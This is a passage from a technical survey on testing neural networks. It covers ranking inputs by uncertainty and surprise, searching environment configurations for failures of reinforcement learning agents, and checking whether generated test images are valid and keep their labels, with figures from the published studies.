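| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 55.8 | 152 s |

The four softmax scores were statistically indistinguishable. They ranked the film reviews identically because all four always give the same order when there are only two classes, in this case positive and negative. *MetaSel* (2025) notes that DeepGini has done better than the other scores in most studies, but that the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities has done best on some datasets.

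Part of the drop on CIFAR-10 comes from the measure, because the network misclassifies almost a third of the images and those can't all come early in the ranking. But the ranking is also worse on these harder photographs. DeepGini covers only about 60% of the distance from a random order to a perfect one, compared with 97% on MNIST.

Another practical problem with surprise is that its performance varies with the training run and the layer used. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained one MNIST classifier 100 times and tested how well surprise separates ordinary digits from altered ones. They measured this by the AUC, the chance that a random altered image scores higher than a random ordinary one. For adversarial images, DSA averaged 0.97 and LSA 0.92, but LSA ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across training runs. The choice of layer matters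 even more. An earlier experiment found an AUC of 0.99 with one layer and 0.82 with another.

Speed is easier to fix. Their faster code cut the time for DSA on a desktop computer from 132 seconds to 4. Using only a third of the training images reduced the AUC for adversarial images by less than 0.01.

### Images that really are ambiguous

A network may be uncertain about an image because the image has no single correct label. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an image truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero chance of being correct. True ambiguity depends on the image and the task, not on the network.

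The researchers inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and found only 18 that looked ambiguous to them. The rest included unreadable images and clear digits that the network should have recognised. The clear digits are the most interesting to a tester because they show that the decision boundary runs through images that people find easy.

Since ambiguous digits are so rare, they generated more with a tool called AmbiGuess. For each pair of digits, it trains an autoencoder whose codes form two separate clusters, then decodes points from the space between them. They added some of these images to the training data, so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. Here is how well several scores separated four kinds of unusual image from ordinary digits, measured by AUC:

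| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Clothing instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average scores of 20 networks | 0.97 | – | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Distance-based surprise | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The uncertainty scores were best at finding ambiguous images, while distance-based surprise was best at finding the other three kinds. LSA's AUC of 0.17 means that it usually gave the ambiguous digits lower surprise scores than ordinary ones.

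The surprise scores would probably do better on ambiguous images if the network had never trained on any. The experiment deliberately separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but in practice an ambiguous digit will often also be unfamiliar.

These results also help explain why distance-based surprise does well here and badly in the APFD table. It detects that an image has changed, but a network can classify many changed images correctly.

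### Results on code and language models

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested seven scores on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify code. The models looked for code fragments that do the same thing (clones), security vulnerabilities or comments admitting to poor code (technical debt). Most of the methods they tested don't simply take the top of a ranking. They draw inputs at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. With 200 labels, the best combination of method and score for each task did as follows:

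| Task | Failures found at random | Failures found by the best combination | Error in estimated accuracy, random | Error in estimated accuracy, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 41 | 97 (RHC-Sampling with DSA) | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 126 (MCUCB with DSA) | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77 | 95 (DeepEST with DeepGini) | 0.034 | 0.084 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because each winner is the best of 84 combinations. A tester choosing in advance would usually do worse. RHC-Sampling with DSA, the winner on clones, found only 68 vulnerability failures, fewer than random picks did. Over all tasks and budgets, the top-two gap and the top score were the most reliable measures for finding failures.

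The random baseline is high because many of these models are inaccurate. The five vulnerability detectors are wrong on about 38% of inputs on average, so even random selection finds many failures. Prioritisation can improve more on random selection when errors are rare.

Recent methods are designed to add information that a single list of softmax scores lacks. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) combines the final margin with how much the network's prediction varied between saved stages of its training. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) combines a measure of ambiguity with one of how unusual the input is. This combination makes sense because the two kinds of score behaved so differently on AmbiGuess's images.

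None of the softmax scores applies directly to a language model that writes free text, because its output is a sequence, not a choice from a fixed list. The obvious substitute is to run the same prompt several times, but a few runs can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, five runs will show no failure 77% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore runs each prompt five times, learns which kinds of prompt tend to fail, and uses these patterns to predict which other prompts would fail over many more runs.

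### Using a ranking

Before relying on a score, a tester should try it on a few hundred labelled inputs from the same source as the unlabelled ones. If the top tenth of the ranking contains hardly more errors than a random tenth, the score isn't worth using. This check matters because, with the code models, the same method and score can be the best choice for one task and worse than random for another.

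Calibration, or how well the softmax scores match how often the network is right, needs a separate check because a ranking can work well even when calibration is poor. A fixed cut-off depends on good calibration. For example, skipping every input with a top score above 0.95 assumes that few of those answers are wrong, but Weiss and Tonella warn that softmax scores typically understate the chance of an error.

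Testers should always label some randomly chosen inputs, because a ranking by uncertainty will keep missing confident errors however many inputs they label. If 2% of all inputs are confident errors, 100 random picks will include at least one 87% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar mixture. A language model judged whether each session with an AI system succeeded, and was right about 82% of the time. One of the paper's methods then collects true labels for the sessions on which the judge is uncertain, and also gives every session a fixed 10% chance of getting a true label.

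The random picks also give a fairer estimate of the overall error rate, which the top-ranked inputs will exaggerate, and they are less likely to be near-copies of each other.

When a confident error turns up, a second person should check the label before anyone blames the network. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined 45 examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, where a language model had given the labelled answer a probability below 0.7%, and found that 75% were mislabelled.

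## Searching environment configurations for failures of reinforcement learning agents

A classifier can score an image in one run, but testing an agent that acts over time requires a whole attempt at a task, called an episode, and a second episode from the same start may end differently. Reinforcement learning trains such agents by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation and chooses an action. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to maximize the reward it collects.

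The test input is a configuration, meaning everything the tester sets before an episode begins, such as the layout of a maze, the masses of a robot's limbs or the shape of a race track. The BeamNG roads were configurations too, but DeepJanus gave each road a single score, which doesn't work when the same configuration can pass in one episode and fail in another.

### The frontier when outcomes depend on chance

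An agent may choose its actions partly at random, and the environment may add randomness of its own. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore give each configuration $x$ a failure probability:

$$f(x) = P(\text{the agent fails} \mid \text{it starts from } x)$$

The frontier of behaviours then becomes a level set, the configurations at which this probability equals a chosen value $\tau$:

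$$F_\tau = \{x : f(x) = \tau\}$$

Suppose a racing agent crashes in 2% of episodes when the tightest bend has a radius of 20 metres, 40% at 16 metres, 60% at 15 metres and 98% at 12 metres. The frontier for $\tau = 0.5$ lies between 15 and 16 metres, but an assessor who tolerates crashes in only 2% of episodes would put it at 20 metres. The choice of $\tau$ shifts the frontier less where the crash probability rises steeply.

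Single episodes can't locate this frontier. If the agent passes once and fails once on the 16-metre track, the two episodes look like a perfect frontier pair, with no distance between them. With enough attempts, the same thing will happen at 20 metres.

To put the 15- and 16-metre tracks on the correct sides of 0.5, a tester has to tell 0.6 from 0.4. The simplest rule is to run each track an odd number of times and go with the majority:

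| Episodes per configuration | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 31 | 13% |
| 67 | 5% |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost, so telling 0.45 from 0.55 takes about 270 episodes.

A tester can save episodes by stopping early, for example as soon as failures outnumber passes by eight or passes outnumber failures by eight. At a failure probability of 0.4 or 0.6, this rule takes 37 episodes on average and gives the wrong answer less than 4% of the time. A configuration that fails only 5% of the time needs about nine episodes, so the tester runs most episodes on configurations near the frontier.

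Fixing the simulator's random seed can make every configuration pass or fail consistently, but the frontier then belongs to that seed.

### Simple mazes that defeat a good navigator

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that look for a goal in a 3D maze from a first-person view. On average, such agents had reached human-level performance. The researchers repeatedly modified a maze, using the agent's measured performance to decide which changes to keep. This search needed no access to the agent's internals.

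The search found mazes in which the agents usually failed to reach the goal, which random sampling almost never produces. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) add in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that the agents kept failing after many of the walls were removed. Removing walls can't block a route, so a solvable maze stays solvable. If a tester removes walls one at a time until the agent usually succeeds, the last two mazes form a frontier pair that differs by a single wall.

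The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with very different architectures, so they are not specific to one training run. The shared weakness probably comes from the mazes used in training.

But *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) points out that the search can produce mazes that the training distribution could never have generated. Failures in these mazes are good evidence that the agent hasn't learned to navigate in general, but much weaker evidence about how often it will fail in mazes like the ones it trained on. The search also has to run the agent on every candidate, which takes too long in slower simulators.

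### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Uesato and colleagues tried to find failures with far fewer episodes. One of their agents drove a simulated race car on tracks described by 12 numbers, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a given starting pose. With random configurations, the typical driver failed once in 1,000 episodes and the typical humanoid once in 110,000. An ordinary search has almost nothing to guide it, because a pass doesn't show how close the agent came to failing.

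Weaker agents fail much more often, and training produces plenty of them. The method uses their failures as follows:

1. During training, record the starting configuration and outcome of each episode, along with how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.
2. Train a network to predict failure from these records, leaving out the earliest part of training, when the agent fails very often.
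3. Draw 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses) and score them all with the predictor.
4. Run the finished agent on the configuration with the highest score. If it passes, return to step 3.

To see why this can work, suppose the failure probability is the product of $g(x)$, the difficulty of the configuration $x$, and $h(\theta)$, the weakness of the agent $\theta$. An early agent that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may get $h$ badly wrong for the finished agent, but the search only uses the order of the configurations, which this error doesn't change. The method doesn't work if the finished agent fails in ways that the earlier ones didn't.

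Uesato and colleagues tested five agents of each kind. The medians were:

| Cost of finding one failure | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Failure predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Random configurations, time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Failure predictor, time including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The headline speed-ups of 198 times for the driver and 3,100 times for the humanoid are measured only in episodes. Including the time to train the predictor reduces them to 27 and 61 times, which is still a large improvement. Random testing is also too easy to pass. A tester could run the median humanoid agent for 300,000 episodes, more than in its entire training, and still have about a 7% chance of seeing no failure.

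An alternative that takes less computation is to replay the configurations that caused failures in training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. However, one humanoid agent passed on every configuration it had previously failed but still failed on others, so passing on past failures is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

It was also hard to identify the safest version of an agent with random testing. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, and random testing found no failures in 36 of them. Using importance sampling guided by the predictor, they selected a version over three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing. Robustness didn't improve steadily during training, so the last version wasn't a safe default.

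These results measure how quickly the search finds a failure, not how close it comes to the frontier. The predictor can't locate the frontier directly either, because it learned from weaker agents and typically overestimates the failure probability. The finished agent may therefore rarely fail on configurations where the predictor outputs 0.5.

A tester could instead take one failing and one passing track, and repeatedly test the track halfway between them. Each driving episode took about ten seconds, so 67 repeats would take about 11 minutes. The halfway track also has to be valid, but the average of two valid tracks can cross itself.

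### Searching with a surrogate

The predictor in these experiments is a surrogate, used in place of running the agent because it takes less computation. Uesato and colleagues use it only to choose among random configurations, whereas Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, uses one to guide a search.

Indago trains a classifier on the passes and failures recorded during the agent's training. It then mutates an environment configuration to raise the predicted chance of failure, using either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm. A saliency method, which estimates how strongly each setting affects the prediction, helps choose which settings to change. Indago runs the agent only on the resulting configurations with the highest predicted chance of failure.

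On a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures overall than Uesato-style sampling, a demanding baseline because it also uses a failure predictor. Indago's failing configurations were about 78% more diverse, and the behaviour they caused was 74% more diverse. Its search could exploit the predictor's mistakes, which waste episodes or hide failures but don't create false ones, because Indago runs the agent before reporting a failure.

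*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) presents a later version of the tool that searches for configurations in which the agent is likely to fail and that also differ from one another. The paper groups the recorded episodes into clusters to count distinct failures, so that small variations on one parking mistake do not count as separate failures.

*DreamTest* (2026) points out that the training records can be out of date, because the finished agent may handle configurations that defeated its earlier versions. It also warns that a search starting from known failures may only find those same failures again. Its own surrogate is a world model, a network that learns how the environment changes over time. As far as its developers know, nobody had used a world model as a surrogate for testing reinforcement learning agents before.

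### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

The frontiers described so far all depend on the agent. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines a boundary that depends only on the environment. A state is bad if every policy is certain to fail from it. In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, Mario is in a bad state once he is falling into a pit with no way out. A boundary state is a state that is not bad but has an available action that can lead to a bad one, such as the last point at which Mario can still jump the pit.

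A depth-first search finds some of these states without using the agent:

1. From the current state, try an action.
2. If Mario dies, go back one state and try another action. If every action there has failed, go back further.
3. Stop when Mario completes the level. The actions that the search didn't have to undo form a reference trace.
4. Mark each state on the trace where an alternative action led to a dead end.

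If actions have random results, the search has to repeat them. To see an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, or 22 for $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$. Tappler and colleagues say this gives 90% confidence that the search has visited any reachable state, but it covers only one rare outcome of one action. If the level contains ten such outcomes, the chance of seeing all of them is only about 35%. The search may therefore label a state a dead end because it missed a rare escape.

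Each test replays the reference trace up to a boundary state, then lets the agent take over for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. Each test was repeated ten times on three agents with different sets of available actions. The agent with the most actions failed about 38% of these tests, while the one that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents took several days on a cluster.

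Ten repetitions are enough for a rough overall comparison but not for ranking individual boundary states. If an agent's true failure rate at one state is 40%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

The safety tests also lack a random baseline. Tappler and colleagues could have let the agents take over at random points on the same trace to check whether boundary states are more dangerous. Some of the failures might come from unfamiliarity instead, since replaying the trace can put an agent in places it would rarely reach on its own. The results offer some support for this, because the agent with the most actions had the fewest problems at the early boundary states, which it had explored most.

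They also tested points shortly before and after each boundary state, as a tester might add ages 19 and 64 to the age check. These extra points exposed failures near two boundary states that had caused no failures in the simpler tests.

### Agents that keep learning

Some agents continue to learn after release, so they may later handle a configuration that they fail in at first. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (2022), Biagiola and Tonella look for the limit of this ability to adapt. Their tool, AlphaTest, changes the environment's parameters, lets the agent continue training in the changed environment and records whether it adapts.

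The adaptation frontier consists of pairs of nearby configurations, one to which the agent adapts and one to which it doesn't. For two parameters, such as a robot's mass and the friction of the floor, AlphaTest draws the result as a heat map. A second heat map shows where successful adaptation made the agent worse at something it could already do. AlphaTest also estimates how much of the parameter space the agent can adapt to. Biagiola and Tonella evaluated it with three learning algorithms in four control environments.

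Locating the frontier between configurations the agent can and can't adapt to takes much more computation, because each point requires a training run instead of an episode. Training is also partly random, so the agent may adapt to a configuration in one run and not in another. Distinguishing a 40% chance of adapting from a 60% chance would take about 67 training runs per configuration, and few testers have the computing power for that. If the agent won't learn after release, testers should instead measure the frontier where it fails without further training.

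### Fuzzing and variety

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduces STARLA, which uses a classifier of faulty episodes to guide a genetic search. The paper tests STARLA on agents for two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole) and getting an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). STARLA found more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes.

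*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) mutates the starting state and keeps a mutant if it lowers the agent's reward or leads to a sequence of states that a coverage model scores as new. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) confirms that the tool finds faults. But it also reports bugs in the tool, parameter values that differ from those in the original evaluation, and significant differences between the tool and the published method. After adding three test subjects and a random baseline, the study advises against using the coverage model. The model's measure of novelty was a poor guide to failures, as neuron coverage was in image classifiers.

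A search can also miss failures by concentrating on a region where it has already found some. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares several methods, each run 20 times with 10,000 tests per run. Quality-diversity search, the family that includes MAP-Elites, found many failures but produced tests with low diversity. On Cart-Pole, it missed the failures that occur when the cart starts almost stationary on the left side of the track, and adding more tests hardly helped.

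The paper's own method, PRT, had the most diverse tests in every environment, and plain random testing came second. But the diversity score measures how evenly the tests spread over the input space, so a method that finds a failing region and examines it closely scores low. The region that quality-diversity search missed on Cart-Pole is better evidence against it than its low diversity score. A grid only encourages variety along its own axes, so a tester should add some random configurations to any search that uses one.

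### Could any policy have succeeded?

An unsolvable configuration is the counterpart of an unreadable digit. A failure counts against the agent only if some policy could have succeeded from the same start. A search that rewards failure alone will be drawn to impossible configurations, because an agent can never reach a goal behind a solid wall. Researchers have several ways to rule these out:

| Check | Example | Evidence that the configuration is solvable |
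|---|---|---|
| Rules for valid configurations | Indago's parking task | The developers' judgement |
| Starting states from successful runs | Uesato and colleagues' humanoid | Another policy stayed standing |
| A recorded solution | Tappler and colleagues' reference trace | One sequence of actions completed the level |
| A second agent | PAIRED, described below | The second agent earned a reward |
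| An exact solver | Small mazes | The solver found a route |

Indago's parking rules require an empty target space and keep the car from starting too far away or too close to the parked cars. These rules are sensible but don't guarantee that every remaining configuration is solvable. For example, an episode also ends when time runs out, so an awkward starting angle might leave too little time for any driver to park. Running a conventional parking program on the failing configurations would provide better evidence of whether they can be solved.

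The humanoid check is stronger because a separately trained agent had already recovered from each starting pose at least once. Uesato and colleagues took the poses from that agent's runs, after discarding the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall.

In the Mario tests, the reference trace provides the same kind of evidence at the boundary states. But one of Tappler and colleagues' additional test suites tries every combination of the last few actions before a boundary state, and some combinations could leave Mario already falling into the pit when the agent takes over. Tappler and colleagues discard a test only if the replay itself consistently ends the episode, so they would count such a test as a failure by the agent even though no policy could pass it.

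Google Research's *PAIRED* avoids favouring unsolvable mazes when it generates mazes for training. It scores each maze by regret, which is the second agent's reward minus the first agent's. If the goal is walled off, both agents get 0, so the regret is 0. If the second agent earns 0.9 on a short route and the first gets lost, the regret is 0.9. If the first agent also gets lost in a maze with a longer route, where the second earns 0.5, the regret is only 0.5. The scoring therefore favours easy mazes that the first agent fails. A tester could use the same score, but it would miss any solvable maze that defeats both agents.

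An exact solver doesn't have this weakness, but it is practical only when the environment is small enough to search completely. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses such a solver to measure the difficulty of each maze for agents built on models that process images and text. Three such models solved only 6 of 150 episodes. The paper attributes the failures partly to the number of steps required and partly to the agents not discovering what objects such as switches do.

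That experiment varied the mazes in a controlled way and didn't search for a boundary. Because the success rate was 4%, a frontier search should start from the solved mazes and make them harder one feature at a time. Each step would need repeated episodes if the model's answers vary from run to run.

When outcomes depend heavily on chance, checking whether any policy could succeed is too weak a test, because a solvable configuration can still cause most of an agent's failures. For example, if an agent fails 60% of the time and the best available policy fails 55% of the time, most of the agent's failures come from the configuration's difficulty. A tester should therefore report both the agent's failure rate and the difference between the two rates, here 5 percentage points. Confirming a difference that small would take over a thousand episodes for each policy.

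## Checking that boundary inputs are valid and correctly labelled

Most generators give a new image the same label as its seed, so a reported failure may be a correct classification of an image whose true class has changed. This risk is greatest in a boundary search, which is designed to move images towards another class.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

Suppose a generator starts from a photograph of the house number 5 and produces three images that the classifier no longer labels "5":

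| New image | Valid? | Realistic? | Keeps its label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crude black-and-white 5 | yes | no | yes |
| A sharp photograph of a 1 | yes | yes | no |
| A photograph too blurred to read | no | yes | no |

Only the first is certainly a failure. On the second, the classifier is right if it outputs "1". The third has no correct answer.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They treat realism as separate from validity, because a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as an animal. Weissl and colleagues are stricter and consider cartoon-like images arguably invalid even when people can identify the object. The stricter view makes sense for a system that only receives camera images.

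An image that keeps its label is valid by definition, but checking validity alone is not enough to confirm the label, because a valid image may have a new one.

### How automated validators work

The two best-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, each train a variational autoencoder (the kind of network SINVAD uses to generate images) on the tested network's training data. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images similar to the training data and is less accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the validator rejects any image that the autoencoder reconstructs too poorly.

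*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced DAIV. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for every pixel, which give a probability of reproducing the original image. To set a threshold on this probability, the tester needs a second dataset that is certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best F-measure, a score that balances the two kinds of error. For MNIST, the error rates were 0.3% in one direction and 1.4% in the other. But telling digits from clothing is much easier than telling a readable 5 from an unreadable one.

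Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car that its surroundings look unfamiliar. It needs no invalid examples. It measures the average squared pixel error on the training images and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the results. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, which fixes the threshold:

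$$\theta = F^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative gamma distribution. On one driving dataset, the fitted curve had shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error was about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at about 0.086. Fewer false alarms therefore mean that more strange images get through.

Neither validator considers the label. A 5 that has become a perfect 6 should pass both.

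Dola and colleagues ran DAIV on the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool, DeepConcolic. It rejected 42% of the images on average, including all of DeepConcolic's. The rejected images also inflated neuron coverage, in one case from 69% to 81%, which is another reason to distrust coverage as a measure of test quality. The 42% is only meaningful if people would reject the same images, which Dola and colleagues didn't test.

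### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella did test this. They ran five generators on classifiers for two digit datasets, MNIST and house numbers, and ran all but DeepJanus on ImageNet as well. Each generator produced 100 reported failures per digit dataset, and the four used on ImageNet produced 20 each there. The seed images all showed a 5 for the digit datasets and a pizza for ImageNet.

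The researchers then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them judged each image. For digits, people chose one of the ten classes or said the image wasn't a digit. Each survey included one obvious image, and the researchers rejected answers from anyone who got it wrong.

In the table, the first percentage in each cell is the share of images judged valid, excluding those on which the two judges disagreed about validity. The second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

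| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| SINVAD | latent code | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | inner layers of a generative network | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | pen strokes | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

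People could read most of the images, but the labels often changed. In the clearest case, SINVAD's images looked like real house numbers, but 91% of the valid ones no longer showed a 5.

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprising, because its pixel changes are small. The photographs have low resolution and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have trouble reading some of the seeds too. Asking people to label the unaltered seeds would show how much of the loss comes from the generator.

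### Where the validators went wrong

On average, the automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Agreement was about 82% for SelfOracle and 75% for DAIV. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but accepting every image would have matched people's judgements more often. People judged about 88% of the images valid, averaged over the generators and datasets, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time.

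DAIV and SelfOracle can wrongly reject readable images that differ from the ones their autoencoders were trained on. DeepJanus redraws house numbers in black and white, but the autoencoders had learned from colour photographs, so they reconstructed the drawings badly. DAIV rejected all 100 drawings and SelfOracle rejected 99. Human assessors agreed on whether 76 of the drawings were readable, and judged that 46 of those were.

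On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image. The two raters agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet images, and judged 4 of those to show no real object. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges and textures, even one that doesn't form an object. DAIV used photographs of celebrities as its invalid examples, but the autoencoder could rebuild many of those too, so no threshold separated the two datasets properly.

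DeepXplore's digits gave the strangest results. Both validators accepted all 18 digits that people rejected, and they rejected most of the 75 that people could read. DeepXplore had turned some seeds almost entirely white or black, and a nearly blank image is presumably easy to rebuild. A readable digit on a grey background is harder, because every MNIST background is black.

People rejected 65 images in the study, excluding DeepJanus's house numbers. DAIV caught 10 of them and SelfOracle caught none. These tools detect images that differ from the training data, whether or not people can read them. The 42% reported by Dola and colleagues is therefore probably too high an estimate of invalid tests. In the later study, DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits that people could read.

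Dola and colleagues also added DAIV's score to DeepXplore's search objective, which produced 5.6 times as many valid digits. But they used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check the results, so this doesn't show that people would find more of the digits readable.

A validator with some human help may do better. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, compare each altered image with its original on 13 measures and train a small classifier to decide whether the change is acceptable. When the classifier's prediction is uncertain, a person decides, and that answer becomes training data. The classifier's accuracy averaged 97% on two datasets, one of them photographs of power-grid equipment with simulated snow, rain and fog. It hasn't been tested on inputs from a boundary search, where a small change to one stroke can alter the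 label while barely affecting most of the 13 measures.

### Correcting a failure count

Suppose DeepJanus reports 100 failures on house numbers. With 61% valid and 9% of those keeping their label, the number of real failures is

$$100 \times 0.61 \times 0.09 \approx 5$$

This assumes that the disputed images resemble the rest. In the study, the raters agreed that 46 of the 100 images were valid and 30 were invalid, and disagreed on the other 24. Nine per cent of 46 is about 4, so the number of real failures is about 4 if none of the disputed images is a real failure, and about 28 if all of them are.

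The calculation also misses one kind of failure. If an image generated from a seed 5 looks like a 3 to people and the classifier outputs "8", the classifier is wrong. A tester can find these cases by comparing the classifier's output with the label people gave.

Correcting the counts changes which generator looks best. Each tool reported 100 failures on house numbers, but after correction only about 61 would remain for DeepXplore, 48 for DLFuzz, 37 for Feature Perturbations, 8 for SINVAD and 5 for DeepJanus. SINVAD's count is this low despite its having the second-highest validity of the five.

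Newer generative models have the same problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated this kind of survey with 364 people. They decided against automated validators because these ignore the label. Here is what remained of the failures found with a diffusion model and large mutations:

| Task | Reported failures | Judged valid by both raters | Valid with the seed's label |
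|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Digits fared worst, probably because a small change can turn one digit into another, whereas no other class looks that much like a pizza. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations do more harm to validity or labels across all the models. But on house numbers, smaller mutations with the same diffusion model left 15 real failures out of 66, compared with 4 out of 95 for larger ones, so a tester should measure the rate again after changing the settings.

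Edited images keep their labels much more often when the generator isn't pushing them towards another class. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses text to guide its edits, people found that 299 of 300 edited images kept their label. Its edits to driving scenes were less reliable and kept the pedestrian in only 11 of the 13 cases on which people reached a consensus.

### Vision-language models as validators

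A vision-language model can check an input's label as well as its validity. *VLTest* (2026) uses one to check tests of other vision-language models, which answer questions about images or match images with captions. The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the seed, its accepted answers and the altered input, but not the tested model's output. It classifies the expected answer as preserved or changed, or the input as invalid, and it can abstain. In a separate call, it checks whether the tested model's output is correct.

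The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In 14.8%, the expected answer had changed, and in 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge abstained. In the remaining 1.4%, the tested model had given a correct answer that wasn't on the list.

To check the judge, two graduate students independently labelled each sampled input, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with 89–94% of the failures the judge had confirmed, depending on the task. Out of 100 apparent failures, the judge would confirm about 82, and people would accept about 75 of those.

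A boundary search such as Mimicry would probably do worse than *VLTest*, because it steers each image towards a tie between two classes. *VLTest* tries its edits in a fixed order and first filters out those likely to change the answer.

It also reports that in 8.3% of the apparent failures where both the image and the text had changed, each edit preserved the answer on its own but the two together changed it. With any generator that accumulates mutations, testers therefore have to check the finished input, even if every step towards it looked harmless.

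Other comparisons between models and people are less encouraging, although they involve grading a model's output instead of checking a test input. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 66.5% of image judgements, where chance would give a little over 50%. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), older models' ratings of generated images correlated with people's ratings at 0.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.91 between people.

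As in differential testing, the judge and the model under test may also make the same mistakes. This can happen even if they come from different model families, as they do in *VLTest*. If both read a damaged 5 as a 6, the judge will dismiss a real failure.

### Having people label the images

For now, a tester should use a model judge to narrow down a large collection and have people label a sample of what it accepts and what it rejects. The labelling could work like this:

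1. Draw the sample at random and mix in some seeds that the generator has only encoded and decoded. In *VLTest*, this step alone changed the expected answer for 2–6% of the seeds.
2. Show each image to at least two people, without the seed's label or the network's answer. Offer every class, plus separate options for "more than one class fits" and "unreadable".
3. Ask a third person about any disagreement. If no two people agree, record the image as ambiguous.
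4. Compare the network's answer with the label people chose.
5. Report how many images were real failures, correct answers, ambiguous or unreadable.

Images still need a second rater when raters can answer "unsure". Weissl and colleagues had about 20 people judge whether a given class was present in each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Only 2.5–7.5% of the cases counted as ambiguous, depending on the generator, but agreement between raters was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People were often sure of their answers and still disagreed. A yes-or-no question about one class also can't show whether a second class fits equally well.

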